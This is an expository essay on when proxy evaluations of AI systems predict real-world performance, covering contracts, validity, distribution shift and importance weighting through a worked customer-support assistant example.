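# Surrogate tasks and surrogate data in evaluating AI systems: when proxy evaluations predict behaviour on the real target

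## Targets, surrogates and contracts

AI evaluation measures how an AI system behaves, usually to help someone decide whether to use it. Evaluators seldom measure behaviour in real use. They test the system on collected questions instead of live requests, on a short task instead of a whole job, or with simulated people instead of real ones, and they often have another program mark the results. Each of these stand-ins is a *surrogate*. The *target* is the behaviour in real use that the evaluator wants to know about. Whether a result on a surrogate supports a claim about the target depends on assumptions that evaluators can state and, in many cases, check.

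Suppose a company wants to put a customer-support assistant on its chat channel, using a language model that can look up orders and company rules. Management will keep the assistant only if it correctly resolves at least 85% of live tickets, where a ticket is one customer's request from first message to close. Before launch, engineers run the assistant on 1,000 old tickets, have a second language model mark the replies, and get a score of 88%. The 85% requirement is the *contract*. The share of live tickets that the assistant will resolve correctly, which is still unknown, is its *contract performance*. The 88% is a surrogate result, and the difference between it and the contract performance is the *surrogate-target gap*. The assistant meets the contract if its contract performance is no more than three points below the surrogate result.

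"Resolved correctly" needs a careful definition before anyone can measure it. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, describe a live assistant much like this one, which answers questions about a referral programme. They count the conversations that close without a human operator but track repeat contact separately, because a closed conversation may leave the problem unsolved: 28.9% of contacts with the new assistant led to another within 48 hours. The opposite mistake is to count every transfer to a human as a failure. *CARE* (2026), which describes a test procedure for customer-service agents, treats an appropriate handoff as a correct outcome and warns that a conversation can reach the right outcome through a bad step. But companies can abuse a generous rule for handoffs. Gupta, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support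 AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, point out that a company can raise customers' satisfaction with its assistant by passing hard cases and frustrated people straight to staff. In the running example, a ticket therefore counts as resolved correctly when an expert who reads the whole conversation and the customer's records finds no false statement along the way and agrees that the assistant solved the problem or that the case really needed a person. The denominator is every live ticket.

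### Trust in a contract, and trust in a test

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2021) introduced this non-legal sense of "contract", drawing on the philosopher Katherine Hawley's account of trust as trust in a commitment. On the paper's definition, a system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the system with that contract if they believe it is trustworthy and accept some exposure to harm if that belief is wrong. Jacovi et al. require the contract to be explicit and to include a context, because a model may classify medical samples well when they resemble its training data and badly when they have unusual features, even though the commitment sounds the same in both cases. For the support assistant, "live tickets" therefore has to mean something like tickets from this company's chat channel, with its current products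 and customers.

People can trust a system for bad reasons. Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* when the system's trustworthiness causes it, meaning that if someone changed the system's ability to keep the contract, the trust would change too. Their example of *unwarranted* trust is a user won over by a polished interface. Good interfaces and good models tend to go together, since both take money, but the user would trust a worse model behind the same interface just as much. A manager who approves the support assistant because the chat window looks professional also has unwarranted trust, even if the assistant happens to be excellent and nobody gets hurt. To tell the two kinds of trust apart, Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring people's trust, handicapping or improving the system, and measuring trust again.

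A manager is better off relying on the 88%, provided that an assistant that was worse at live tickets would have scored lower on the test. Jacovi and colleagues call trust that rests on observed behaviour *extrinsic*, and describe it as "in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme". This kind of trust has two independent requirements, a trustworthy system and a trustworthy scheme. They describe a scheme as trustworthy if its cases have the same distribution as the cases that will come up in use, or if a system can pass only by being capable of keeping the contract, and they present these two conditions as equivalent.

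For a test set, matching live traffic isn't quite the same as being useful for a particular contract. An assistant that truly resolves 84% of tickets will, by luck, reach 85% on a random sample of 200 live tickets about four times in ten, even though the distributions match perfectly. A test set can also be useful for a contract without resembling live traffic. Jacovi and colleagues make this point when they note that evaluators can control what goes into a test set, which they can't do with live data, and can build one to test fairness or robustness to attack.

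The paper also lists an evaluator's assumptions when using data to validate a system: that the data, including the labels, accurately represent their source; that the source changes little over time; and that the metric represents the contract, so that a good result implies the system can fulfil the contract.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, use "evaluation contract" to mean a statement of the assumptions an evaluator needs before treating operational data, such as crash reports from automated cars, as evidence for a claim. These assumptions are about the measurement, whereas a contract in Jacovi and colleagues' sense states what the system has to do.

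A *bridging assumption* is a premise that links a surrogate result to a claim about the target. The bridge metaphor comes from the test theorist Michael Kane. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses it to describe inferences from benchmark scores as a series of spans, each of which depends on a condition that new evidence can undermine.

### The target and the surrogate as averages

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, writes a system's performance on one instance of a task as an expected value, and keeps the task apart from the distribution over its instances. Averaging over that distribution gives the target. Let $x$ be a ticket and let $P$ be the *deployment distribution*, the mix of tickets and situations that the assistant $\pi$ meets in real use, with their frequencies. Let $g(\pi, x; t, u, e)$ be the grader's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure, on what the assistant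 does with ticket $x$ when it performs task $t$ with people $u$ in environment $e$. Contract performance is then

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[g(\pi, x;\, t, u, e)\big].$$

The surrogate is an average of the same kind with at least one part replaced:

$$\theta' = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[g'(\pi, x;\, t', u', e')\big].$$

The engineers' 88% is an estimate of $\theta'$ from 1,000 tickets, which can be written $\hat\theta'$. The surrogate-target gap therefore has two components:

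$$\hat\theta' - \theta = (\hat\theta' - \theta') + (\theta' - \theta).$$

The first bracket is sampling error. If the tickets are independent draws from $Q$, its standard error at this sample size is about one percentage point, and more tickets will shrink it. The second bracket comes from the replacement, so more tickets of the same kind will not reduce it. Published error bars usually cover at most the first bracket.

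Suppose, for example, that the engineers replaced nothing except the mix of tickets, and that for each kind of ticket the assistant does exactly as well in live use as in the test:

| Kind of ticket | Success rate | Share of live tickets | Share of test tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery status | 95% | 50% | 60% |
| Refund | 85% | 30% | 30% |
| Disputed charge | 55% | 20% | 10% |
| Overall success | | 84% | 88% |

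The live average is $0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.55 = 0.84$. The assistant breaks its contract even though every success rate in the table is accurate.

The first bracket fits a distinction in a 2026 publication on statistical models for AI evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute. It separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which in ExecutiveGov's summary is performance "across a broader population of similar questions". Generalized accuracy corresponds to $\theta'$. It extends beyond the particular 1,000 tickets only to similar ones, and live tickets may differ. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) accordingly treats a benchmark's interpretation and a deployment criterion as separate claims that need separate evidence.

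Writing the target down this way also forces an evaluator to define it. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, adapt a framework from clinical trials in which the quantity to estimate has four elements: a population, a way of acquiring and handling data, a metric and a method of aggregation. If the data handling changes the quantity being estimated, they want the evaluator to state the new quantity openly. Their example is their own work on software that groups patents by inventor. Annotators built the "true" groups by correcting the software's output, so they tended to leave its less obvious errors in place. The team had therefore estimated the distance between the output and a corrected version of it, which was useful for improving the software but was not its true accuracy.

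### What evaluators replace

The formula has five parts that a test can replace, and customer support offers a real case of each.

- Inputs ($P$ becomes $Q$). Stoianov and colleagues' offline benchmark consists of 500 production conversations that the previous bot had failed to automate and a human operator had handled. The easy requests, which the old bot had closed by itself, are missing.
- Task ($t$). The same benchmark has the assistant write one response and stops there, while a live customer can answer back, add a detail or turn out to have meant something else.
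- People ($u$). At Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, let language models play the customers. Each synthetic customer has a goal and a style of writing, and reacts to what the assistant has just written.
- Environment ($e$). In the same simulations the assistant's requests to the bank's systems never arrive. A mock layer intercepts them and returns invented but consistent records, so a fault in the real systems would go unnoticed.
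- Grader ($g$). Intercom, which sells a support agent called Fin, bills its clients for each "resolution". One kind is a customer's confirmation that the answer helped. Another is a customer leaving after an answer without asking for more help, and this includes customers who leave frustrated, unless Fin notices and passes them to a human. The customer's silence takes the place of a judgement that the answer was correct.

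Most tests replace several parts at once. Stoianov and colleagues' benchmark changes the inputs and the task, and uses a language model as the grader. When its figures differ from live ones, we cannot tell from the difference alone which replacement caused it.

### Contracts of different forms

The 85% contract sets a minimum for an average, $\theta \ge 0.85$. Other contracts concern other features of the same live behaviour, and a surrogate that works for one contract may be useless for another.

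A company might promise a minimum success rate for its worst-served group of customers, or equal treatment of groups. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of the contract "I trust you to not discriminate based on race", for which they suggest large and convincing test collections from people of different races. The engineers' 1,000 tickets would be a poor test of such a promise if only ten came from customers who write in Spanish, because a single failure would change that group's success rate by ten percentage points and the overall rate by only 0.1. A test set with 500 tickets from every group gives a usable rate for each group, but its unweighted average does not represent the company's actual customers, because the groups differ in size.

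Some decisions need only a ranking, for instance whether a new assistant is better than the current one. A grader that is too strict may do no harm here, since the order stays the same if it takes ten points off both systems. A wrong mix of inputs is more dangerous because it can change the order. Binette and Reiter compare how well two small open models from 2023 follow format instructions. Llama 2 7B succeeded on 88% of easy questions and 36% of hard ones, and Mistral 7B on 80% and 45%. Llama therefore scores higher overall until hard questions make up about 47% of the total, and Mistral scores higher beyond that.

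Stoianov and colleagues had to choose among three versions of their assistant, and two of their offline measures ranked the style-trained version and the final version in opposite orders. The first measure was how closely replies matched templates drawn from human operators' answers, and the style-trained version beat the final one in 74.2% of the comparisons that had a winner. In the live trial, however, the style-trained version closed 78.6% of conversations without an operator, while the final version closed 84.4%. The second measure was the share of answers that a model judge flagged for unsupported claims or broken rules, which was 23.5% for the style-trained version and 8.6% for the final one. Using this measure would have led to the right choice, but it would have been far off as a forecast of the error rate in use, because expert reviewers found critical errors in only 0.9% of the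 final version's live conversations. The 8.6% and 0.9% figures count different faults on different inputs, which matters much more for predicting an error rate than for choosing a version.

A contract can also set a ceiling on harm. Stoianov and colleagues required critical errors in fewer than 5% of the live segments that experts reviewed. They found such errors in 0.7% of 722 segments, with a 95% confidence interval reaching up to 1.6%, so the sample was large enough for a 5% ceiling. Suppose the support company allows one disclosure of another customer's data per 10,000 tickets. An assistant that discloses data ten times as often, once per 1,000 tickets, would still have about a 37% chance of getting through the engineers' 1,000 tickets without a disclosure ($0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$). A sample of 1,000 tickets is therefore too small to check this ceiling, though it is large enough to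 estimate an average to within a couple of points.

### Why anyone uses a surrogate

Burden argues that calling a system fit for purpose means predicting that it will perform acceptably on later instances of its task. Those later instances, such as next spring's tickets, are the target, and evaluators need a stand-in because they cannot observe them yet.

The assistant may also change in the meantime. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, treats retraining as part of what AI systems are, and proposes that a system remains the same one through such changes if it keeps its function, its criteria of trustworthiness and a compatible level of trustworthiness. If that is right, the company cannot use the claim that this is still the same assistant to argue that last year's test still applies. It would first have to show that the updated assistant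 meets its contract about as well as before, which is the question it needs to answer.

Live trials are possible once a system is good enough to risk, but mistakes can still be expensive. Gupta and colleagues, also at Nubank, note that one poor interaction can drive a customer away and that one wrong action in a bank can cause a large loss. Support conversations also contain balances and addresses, which limits who may read them and where they may be processed. To protect privacy, Stoianov and colleagues replaced personal data with synthetic substitutes before sending anything to an outside model, which made a small part of their input surrogate data. Live trials are also slow. Alcobaça and colleagues screened 29 configurations of Nubank's card-support agent in over 16,000 simulated conversations before putting the selected model in front of customers, and they report that simulation made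 their development and deployment cycle 4.8 times faster.

Even a live trial covers only some customers for some days. The final version of Stoianov and colleagues' assistant closed 84.4% of conversations without an operator in a nine-day trial and 80.8% in a later eight-day test, while the old bot it was competing with closed 63.3% in both periods. A company that had promised 82% would have met that figure only in the first period.

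## What it means for a surrogate to predict its target

Suppose the support company tests three models and later measures all three in live use.

| Model | Surrogate score | Live success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% |
| B | 80% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 40% |

The test predicted the *ranking* of the models in live use exactly, but it got the *level* wrong by 30 points for every model. If the contract requires 55%, the test also got the *verdict* wrong for two of the three models, because all three clear 55% on the test but only A clears it with real customers.

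A test can also predict the *direction of a change*, correctly or incorrectly. Suppose the engineers rewrite A's prompt, and its test score rises from 90% to 92% while its live success rate falls from 60% to 58%. A is still the best model on both measures, so the ranking is still correct. But adopting the new prompt because of its higher test score would make the assistant worse.

If a test predicted the exact live score of every system and every version, it would also show how the systems rank, whether a new version is better or worse, and whether each system meets a required score. A test with small errors can get any of these wrong. Suppose two assistants score 84% and 86% on the test but 86% and 84% in live use. The test is off by only two points for each, but it ranks them in the wrong order, and if a contract requires 85%, it gives the wrong verdict on both. A test with a larger error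 can still give the right verdict. An assistant that scores 97% on the test and 87% live meets the 85% requirement in both cases, although the test is off by ten points.

In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel (2026) proposes ranking configurations of AI agents by "predictive validity", defined as the correlation between their ranks in the original test and in a new setting. Models A, B and C have a rank correlation of 1, which is enough for the company to choose the best of them but not to decide whether to launch it. If the company knew that live rates always fall 30 points below test scores, it could require 85% on the test and make every launch decision correctly. But someone has to measure live use to find the size of that drop, because it can't be learned from the test scores.

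### Outputs, systems, users and interventions

Evidence that a surrogate predicts its target can be about different units. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) lists four: a single output, a whole model, a user within a trial, and an intervention.

For single outputs, the usual evidence is agreement between an automatic judge and people. At Nubank, Gupta and colleagues had three analysts label samples from support conversations, and their tuned judges matched the majority label on 73% to 89% of held-out samples, depending on the criterion. The 89% is less impressive than it sounds because it comes from a test split of about 27 samples, on which a judge that always gave the more common label would have scored 78%.

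For whole models, an evaluator might check whether the models with higher benchmark scores are also the ones people prefer.

Evidence about users requires measuring both the surrogate and the target on the same person. A company could score each live conversation, record whether that customer came back within seven days, and then check whether customers with equal scores return equally often under the old assistant and the new one. Schultzberg points out that an ordinary offline test can't provide this evidence, because it scores outputs while the live metric records what users do, so the two measurements aren't taken on the same unit.

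Evidence about interventions pairs each past change's effect on the surrogate with its effect on the target. Gupta and colleagues plot such pairs for ten variants of a card-delivery agent, each compared with the same baseline. The two variants with the largest offline improvements, which cut the average failure rate by roughly 20 to 25 points, also had the largest gains in customer satisfaction, while a variant that barely improved offline brought almost no gain. They call the correlation strong but give no coefficient. The variants built on one another, so they are not ten independent trials. The team had also used the offline scores to drop unpromising candidates, so the plot can't show how often a change that looked bad offline would have pleased customers.

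A surrogate that predicts its target well for individual outputs may still predict poorly which assistant is better. Imagine a judge that agrees with experts on 90% of outputs from each of two assistants. The first assistant is right 80 times in 100, and the judge wrongly passes ten of its failures, for a score of 90. The second is right 84 times in 100, and the judge wrongly fails ten of its successes, for a score of 74. The judge therefore ranks the two assistants in the wrong order. Schultzberg proves that a surrogate can also be good evidence about users without being good evidence about interventions, and vice versa.

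### Four kinds of validity

Psychologists and educational researchers have long studied *validity*, which concerns when a test score supports a claim about something beyond the test. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes Cronbach and Meehl (1955): "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." *The Benchmarking Epistemology* likewise treats validity as a feature of how people interpret or use a score. On this view, the engineers need to validate the inference from 88% on their 1,000 tickets to a claim about live ones, not the tickets themselves.

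*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a set of airline-booking tasks on which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the time, so a score on those tasks partly reflects something other than skill at booking. *Content validity* is the degree to which a test covers the different parts of that property. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney et al., 2026) reports far fewer test items for programming in Go than in Python, so a high "programming" score may mostly reflect skill in Python.

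*Predictive validity* is how well scores forecast a separately measured outcome, so assessing it requires an outcome that can be measured. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) leaves out *criterion validity*, the broader category that includes predictive validity, because the properties under review had no established gold-standard measure. *External validity* is the degree to which a finding holds in new circumstances, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) divides into persons, settings, treatments and outcomes.

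A score can accurately predict an outcome (predictive validity) without measuring the trait that people take it to measure (construct validity). *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes a hiring system that forecasts how long employees will stay. Even if the forecasts are accurate, a short predicted stay doesn't show that someone lacks diligence, since people also leave because of working conditions or better offers.

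The 85% contract requires less than that employer does. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish a *criterion*, which an evaluator can measure directly, from a *construct*, such as mathematical reasoning, which an evaluator can only infer. The share of live tickets that experts judge correctly resolved is a criterion. The engineers need to show that their test predicts this share for the company's own customers, but they don't need to show that the assistant understands those customers.

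Evaluators who can't measure the target sometimes compare one surrogate with another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that safety benchmarks assigned the same concept often produce only weakly correlated model rankings. Diddee and colleagues found that models near the top of one test about Hinduism could rank near the bottom on another benchmark's items about the same subject. Such disagreement is a useful warning, because conflicting rankings can't both be right about the same use. Agreement between surrogates is weaker evidence that they predict the target, since they may share a fault.

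### The argument, premise by premise

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* gives the general form of the inference as $M \wedge A \rightarrow I$, where a measurement $M$ and assumptions $A$ together yield an inference $I$. For the support assistant, the argument might run as follows.

1. On tickets like those in the test, marked in the same way, the assistant succeeds about 88% of the time.
2. Assistants of this type do at most one percentage point worse in live use than on this test.
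3. That relation holds for this assistant and this company's customers now.
4. Therefore the assistant correctly resolves at least 85% of live tickets.

The one point in the stated relation follows from the size of the test. With 1,000 tickets the 95% margin of error is about two points. If $\varepsilon$ is that margin and $\delta$ is the largest shortfall of live use against the test, then

$$\theta \ge \hat\theta' - \varepsilon - \delta = 0.88 - 0.02 - \delta,$$

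which reaches 0.85 only if $\delta$ is at most 0.01.

The engineers can defend the 88% with the test itself if it has enough independently drawn tickets that weren't used to build the assistant. Many evaluators offer no such defence of their results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

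No number of test tickets can establish how the test results relate to live use. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* connects this problem with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's riddle about emeralds. Every emerald examined so far fits both the hypothesis that emeralds are green and the hypothesis that they are "grue", which means green if examined up to now and blue if examined later. In the same way, the engineers' results fit both "this assistant resolves 88% of customers' tickets" and "this assistant resolves 88% of the tickets that end up in our archive", and results from more archived tickets will fit both equally well.

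Knowing which tickets arrive in live use does not settle the matter either, as a small example makes clear. A filter sends every ticket that mentions a charge to a human. In a test set of 1,000 tickets, 500 really need a human. The filter catches 300 of them and also sends on 100 of the other 500, so it is right 70% of the time. In live use nobody has checked which tickets need a human, but the engineers can count that 52% mention a charge, up from 40% in the test. Two accounts fit everything they know:

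- Customers mention charges more often, but a ticket with or without such a mention is as likely to need a human as before. The filter is right on 75% of the tickets that mention a charge and on two thirds of the rest, so its live accuracy is $0.52 \times 0.75 + 0.48 \times 0.667 = 0.71$.
- More tickets need a human, 80% instead of 50%, but customers of each sort write as they did before. The filter catches 60% of the tickets that need a human and correctly leaves alone 80% of the others, so its live accuracy is $0.80 \times 0.60 + 0.20 \times 0.80 = 0.64$.

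The example follows one in Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, which also proves the general result. Even if we know the full labelled test distribution and the full distribution of live inputs, we can determine an arbitrary classifier's live accuracy only if an assumption about the shift also lets us determine how the correct live labels depend on the inputs. Every method of estimating live accuracy from such data therefore relies on such an assumption, whether or not its users state it. *From More to Better* (2026) makes a similar point about experiments on simulated respondents. Like observational studies with millions of data points, these experiments support a decision about real users only under assumptions that connect the experiments to those users.

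The test data also can't show that the relation holds for this assistant now, even if it held for earlier ones. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* lists five things to compare: the object, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. The company might have learned its one-point relation from assistants without access to customer records, on tickets in English, with a different grader, before its refund rules changed. For each mismatch, the company needs either a reason to think it makes no difference or new evidence.

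### Three kinds of bridging assumption

Engineers might assume *equal behaviour on like inputs*, meaning that a refund request in the test is as likely to succeed as one from a live customer. If every kind of live ticket also occurs in the test, they can then adjust the test result to the live mix of tickets without any live verdicts, as in the earlier step from 88% to 84%. The weak point is what counts as "like", because two refund requests can match in topic and length even though one comes from a customer who has already asked twice.

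They might instead rely on *a stable relation learned from earlier cases*. If the company's last eight assistants did three to five points worse live than on the test, the ninth should land between 83% and 85%. This doesn't require knowing why the gap exists, but the ninth assistant has to resemble the other eight in whatever causes it. Schultzberg makes a version of this assumption, treating past changes and the next one as independent draws from the same population, and calls it the strongest assumption in the paper. Garg and colleagues raise a similar worry about methods that fit a line through several labelled datasets to predict accuracy on a new one, and they show a failure on a real-world shift.

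The third option is *a sample on which both the surrogate and the target were measured*. Experts mark 300 random live tickets that the automatic grader has also marked, and the company uses the average difference between their verdicts to correct the grader's score on the other live tickets. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) develops this idea for cases where the sample differs from the target population. The company still has to assume that the sample, after any adjustment, represents the remaining tickets and that the experts apply the contract's definition of success. These assumptions are usually easier to defend than a claim about how an assistant will behave on tickets nobody has checked, but the method takes expert time and can't begin until the assistant has handled some live tickets.

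A claim may depend on several inferences, and each can be sound without the combination supporting the claim. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* gives the example of a model that answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant texts, and of lawyers who catch 99% of invented citations in drafts from a research tool. Neither study looked for omissions, so both figures can be true even if a fifth of the finished memos omit a controlling case. In a similar real case, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools retrieve from trusted databases, but a later evaluation found that the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

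### Whether a realistic test needs a bridge

One might object that only artificial tests need an argument connecting their results to the target, and that a sufficiently realistic test doesn't. The case for realism is serious. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks can't account for how people use a system and act on its output, and calls for field testing in the settings where people will use it. Direct evidence from the target can also make a long argument unnecessary. A law firm that checks a sample of its own finished memos doesn't have to show that the underlying model is good at legal reasoning in general.

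But no test copies everything, so calling a test realistic enough assumes that the missing features make no difference. A simulation may reproduce customers' typing errors and impatience but leave out the order system's slow responses at the end of the month. If those delays cause failures, the simulation will overestimate the live success rate, however lifelike the conversations are. Treating the two rates as equal assumes that the AI system behaves the same way on similar inputs, and the quality of the imitation can't confirm that assumption. A crude test may even be the better predictor if its relation to live use is known. Subtracting 30 points from the scores of A, B and C gives their live rates exactly, while a lifelike test with an error of unknown size can't give an exact forecast.

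A live trial comes closest to needing no inference from the test to the target, but *When benchmark inferences do not compose* treats even the step from the trial's result to a later period as a further inference that needs its own support. The company can check how well results from earlier weeks have predicted later ones, and it can specify in advance which changes, such as a new product or a new model, will lead it to run the trial again.

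## Same task, different data: reweighting a test set to match real use

Suppose the engineers' 1,000 test tickets involve the same task as live tickets, and experts mark both in the same way. If the two sets differ only in how often each kind of ticket occurs, the engineers can correct the score by reweighting, as they did earlier when it fell from 88% to 84%. Other kinds of difference can look similar in the data, and reweighting then gives a wrong answer.

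### Covariate, concept and label shift

Let $x$ be what the engineers record about a ticket, such as its kind, and let $s$ be 1 if the assistant resolves the ticket and 0 if not. As before, $Q$ is the distribution of the test data and $P$ is the distribution of live data.

*Covariate shift* means that the mix of inputs changes ($P(x) \neq Q(x)$) while the chance of success on each kind of input stays the same ($P(s \mid x) = Q(s \mid x)$). For example, the company starts selling subscriptions and billing disputes grow from a fifth of tickets to half, but the assistant still resolves the same share of disputes.

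*Concept shift* means the chance of success changes on the same kind of input: $P(s \mid x) \neq Q(s \mid x)$. If the company shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30 and the assistant keeps quoting the old rule, the assistant will fail on tickets it used to resolve, even if customers write the same words.

Under *label shift*, the mix of correct answers $y$ changes, but the distribution of inputs $x$ that go with each answer stays the same: $P(y) \neq Q(y)$, but $P(x \mid y) = Q(x \mid y)$. For example, an assistant might have to decide which tickets need a human. After a fault in the payment system, more customers need one, but those who do write the same sorts of messages as before. Label shift usually also changes the chance of success on a given input, because a message about a charge is now more likely to come from someone who needs a human, so a correction designed for covariate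 shift will usually be wrong. This is why the filter that sends tickets mentioning a charge to a human had an estimated live accuracy of 71% under one assumption and 64% under the other.

### The weights

The standard correction for covariate shift is *importance weighting*. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces the definition of covariate shift to the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira, who in 2000 proposed weighting training examples by the ratio of their frequency in use to their frequency in training. The same ratio works for evaluation. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) uses it to estimate how well an already trained sound classifier will perform in use.

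The derivation is short. Let $m(x)$ be the chance of success on a ticket of kind $x$, which under covariate shift is the same in the test and in live use. Then

$$\theta = \sum_x P(x)\,m(x) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,m(x) = \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[w(x)\,s\big], \qquad w(x) = \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The middle step multiplies and divides by $Q(x)$, so every kind of ticket that occurs in live use must have some chance of appearing in the test. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) defines a deployment-weighted benchmark score with the same ratio and under the same two conditions.

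Suppose 80% of the test tickets are simple and 20% are billing disputes, while live traffic is half and half.

| Kind of ticket | Test tickets | Resolved | Live share | Weight | Weighted tickets | Weighted resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 800 | 760 (95%) | 50% | 0.625 | 500 | 475 |
| Billing dispute | 200 | 120 (60%) | 50% | 2.5 | 500 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 880 (88%) | | | 1,000 | 775 (77.5%) |

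The assistant scores 88% on the test but resolves only 77.5% of live tickets, which falls short of the 85% its contract requires. The engineers can conclude this without knowing the exact live mix. If a share $b$ of live tickets are disputes, the live success rate is $0.95 - 0.35b$, which is below 85% whenever disputes make up more than about 29% of live tickets.

As with Llama 2 and Mistral, a different mix can change which system ranks first. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that language model rankings on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers, differ substantially between categories of prompt. The paper also presents an interface that lets users weight the categories themselves.

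Corrections can be larger when the event of interest is rare. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) tests language models on spotting money laundering. Only 0.12% of cases in the full data are illicit, and the reduced test set keeps all of these but only some of the legitimate cases. On the reduced set, the model GPT-OSS-20B had an F1 score of 46.4%, where F1 combines the share of illicit cases that a model flags with the share of its flags that are right. Reweighting the results to match the full data lowered its F1 to 0.24%, slightly below the score of a program that flags everything. The model still caught 79% of the illicit cases, but only about one flag in 850 was right.

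### What weighting costs

In the weighted estimate, half of the result rests on only 200 disputes. A formula due to the statistician Leslie Kish expresses the loss of precision as an *effective sample size*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{800 \times 0.625^2 + 200 \times 2.5^2} = 640.$$

The 1,000 test tickets carry about as much information as 640 tickets drawn at random from live traffic, but this approximation ignores the outcomes. Here the disputes have both larger weights and less predictable outcomes, so the standard error of the 77.5% is about 1.8 points, about the same as 550 random live tickets would give. The 95% interval is roughly 74% to 81%, and no value in that range meets the contract.

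*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) describes dashboards that show Kish's effective sample size beside the confidence interval, so that people who rely on a metric can see when uneven weights have made it imprecise. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) gives the example of 10,000 simulated customers who have an effective sample size of only 100 after weighting to match a firm's real customers, because a few of the simulated ones carry most of the weight.

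Evaluators can reduce the variance by raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1, a method that *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) also traces to Shimodaira's paper. With a power of one half, the effective sample size in the example rises from 640 to 900, which makes the estimate more precise. But the estimate becomes 83.3%, because the flattened weights correspond to traffic in which only a third of the tickets are disputes, which doesn't match the company's real traffic.

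### Finding the weights

Sometimes evaluators know the ratio because they chose it. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company test set drawn from about 100,000 monthly requests, many of them from a few templates. The sampler gives each template test cases in proportion to the square root of its frequency, so a template with 10,000 requests a month gets ten times as many cases as one with 100, rather than a hundred times. Weighting each case by the square root of its template's frequency would restore the live proportions between templates, but not within them, because the sampler picks requests within a template for variety rather than at random.

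Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, recommend that evaluators select cases at random with known probabilities and weight each case by the inverse of its probability. For the support company, this would mean drawing test tickets from recent live traffic, perhaps with extra disputes, and recording each ticket's chance of being selected.

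An archive that grew up by accident comes with no such probabilities, and free text may not fall into a short list of kinds that someone can count. Evaluators can then train a classifier to tell test inputs from live ones. If it sees $n_Q$ test tickets and $n_P$ live tickets, and $c(x)$ is its probability that ticket $x$ is live, then for a perfectly calibrated classifier

$$\frac{c(x)}{1 - c(x)} = \frac{n_P}{n_Q} \cdot \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

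The odds that a ticket is live are proportional to its weight, and *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) uses this relationship to estimate weights. With 1,000 tickets from each source, 500 of the 700 disputes are live, so the odds that a dispute is live are 500 to 200, or 2.5, the same weight that counting gave. This doesn't require anyone to mark the live tickets. *Fisher Random Walk* (2025), on comparing language models, notes that estimating such a ratio takes only extra samples of the inputs and is much easier than estimating how well the models perform.

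The weights depend heavily on which features the classifier is given. If it is given only the length of each ticket, it may not be able to distinguish live tickets from test tickets, and every ticket will get a weight near 1. If it is given dates or order numbers, it can separate nearly all live tickets from nearly all test tickets. The few test tickets that look live will then get enormous weights, even though a date by itself may not affect whether the assistant succeeds. The engineers need features that affect success and whose mix may differ between the test set and live use.

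Weights also go out of date. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared English prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. On a measure of the overlap between two collections of text, where a value near 0 means a large difference, the prompts averaged 0.54 between periods and only 0.05 between regions such as California and Tokyo. A company that expands abroad should probably recount its tickets to update the weights.

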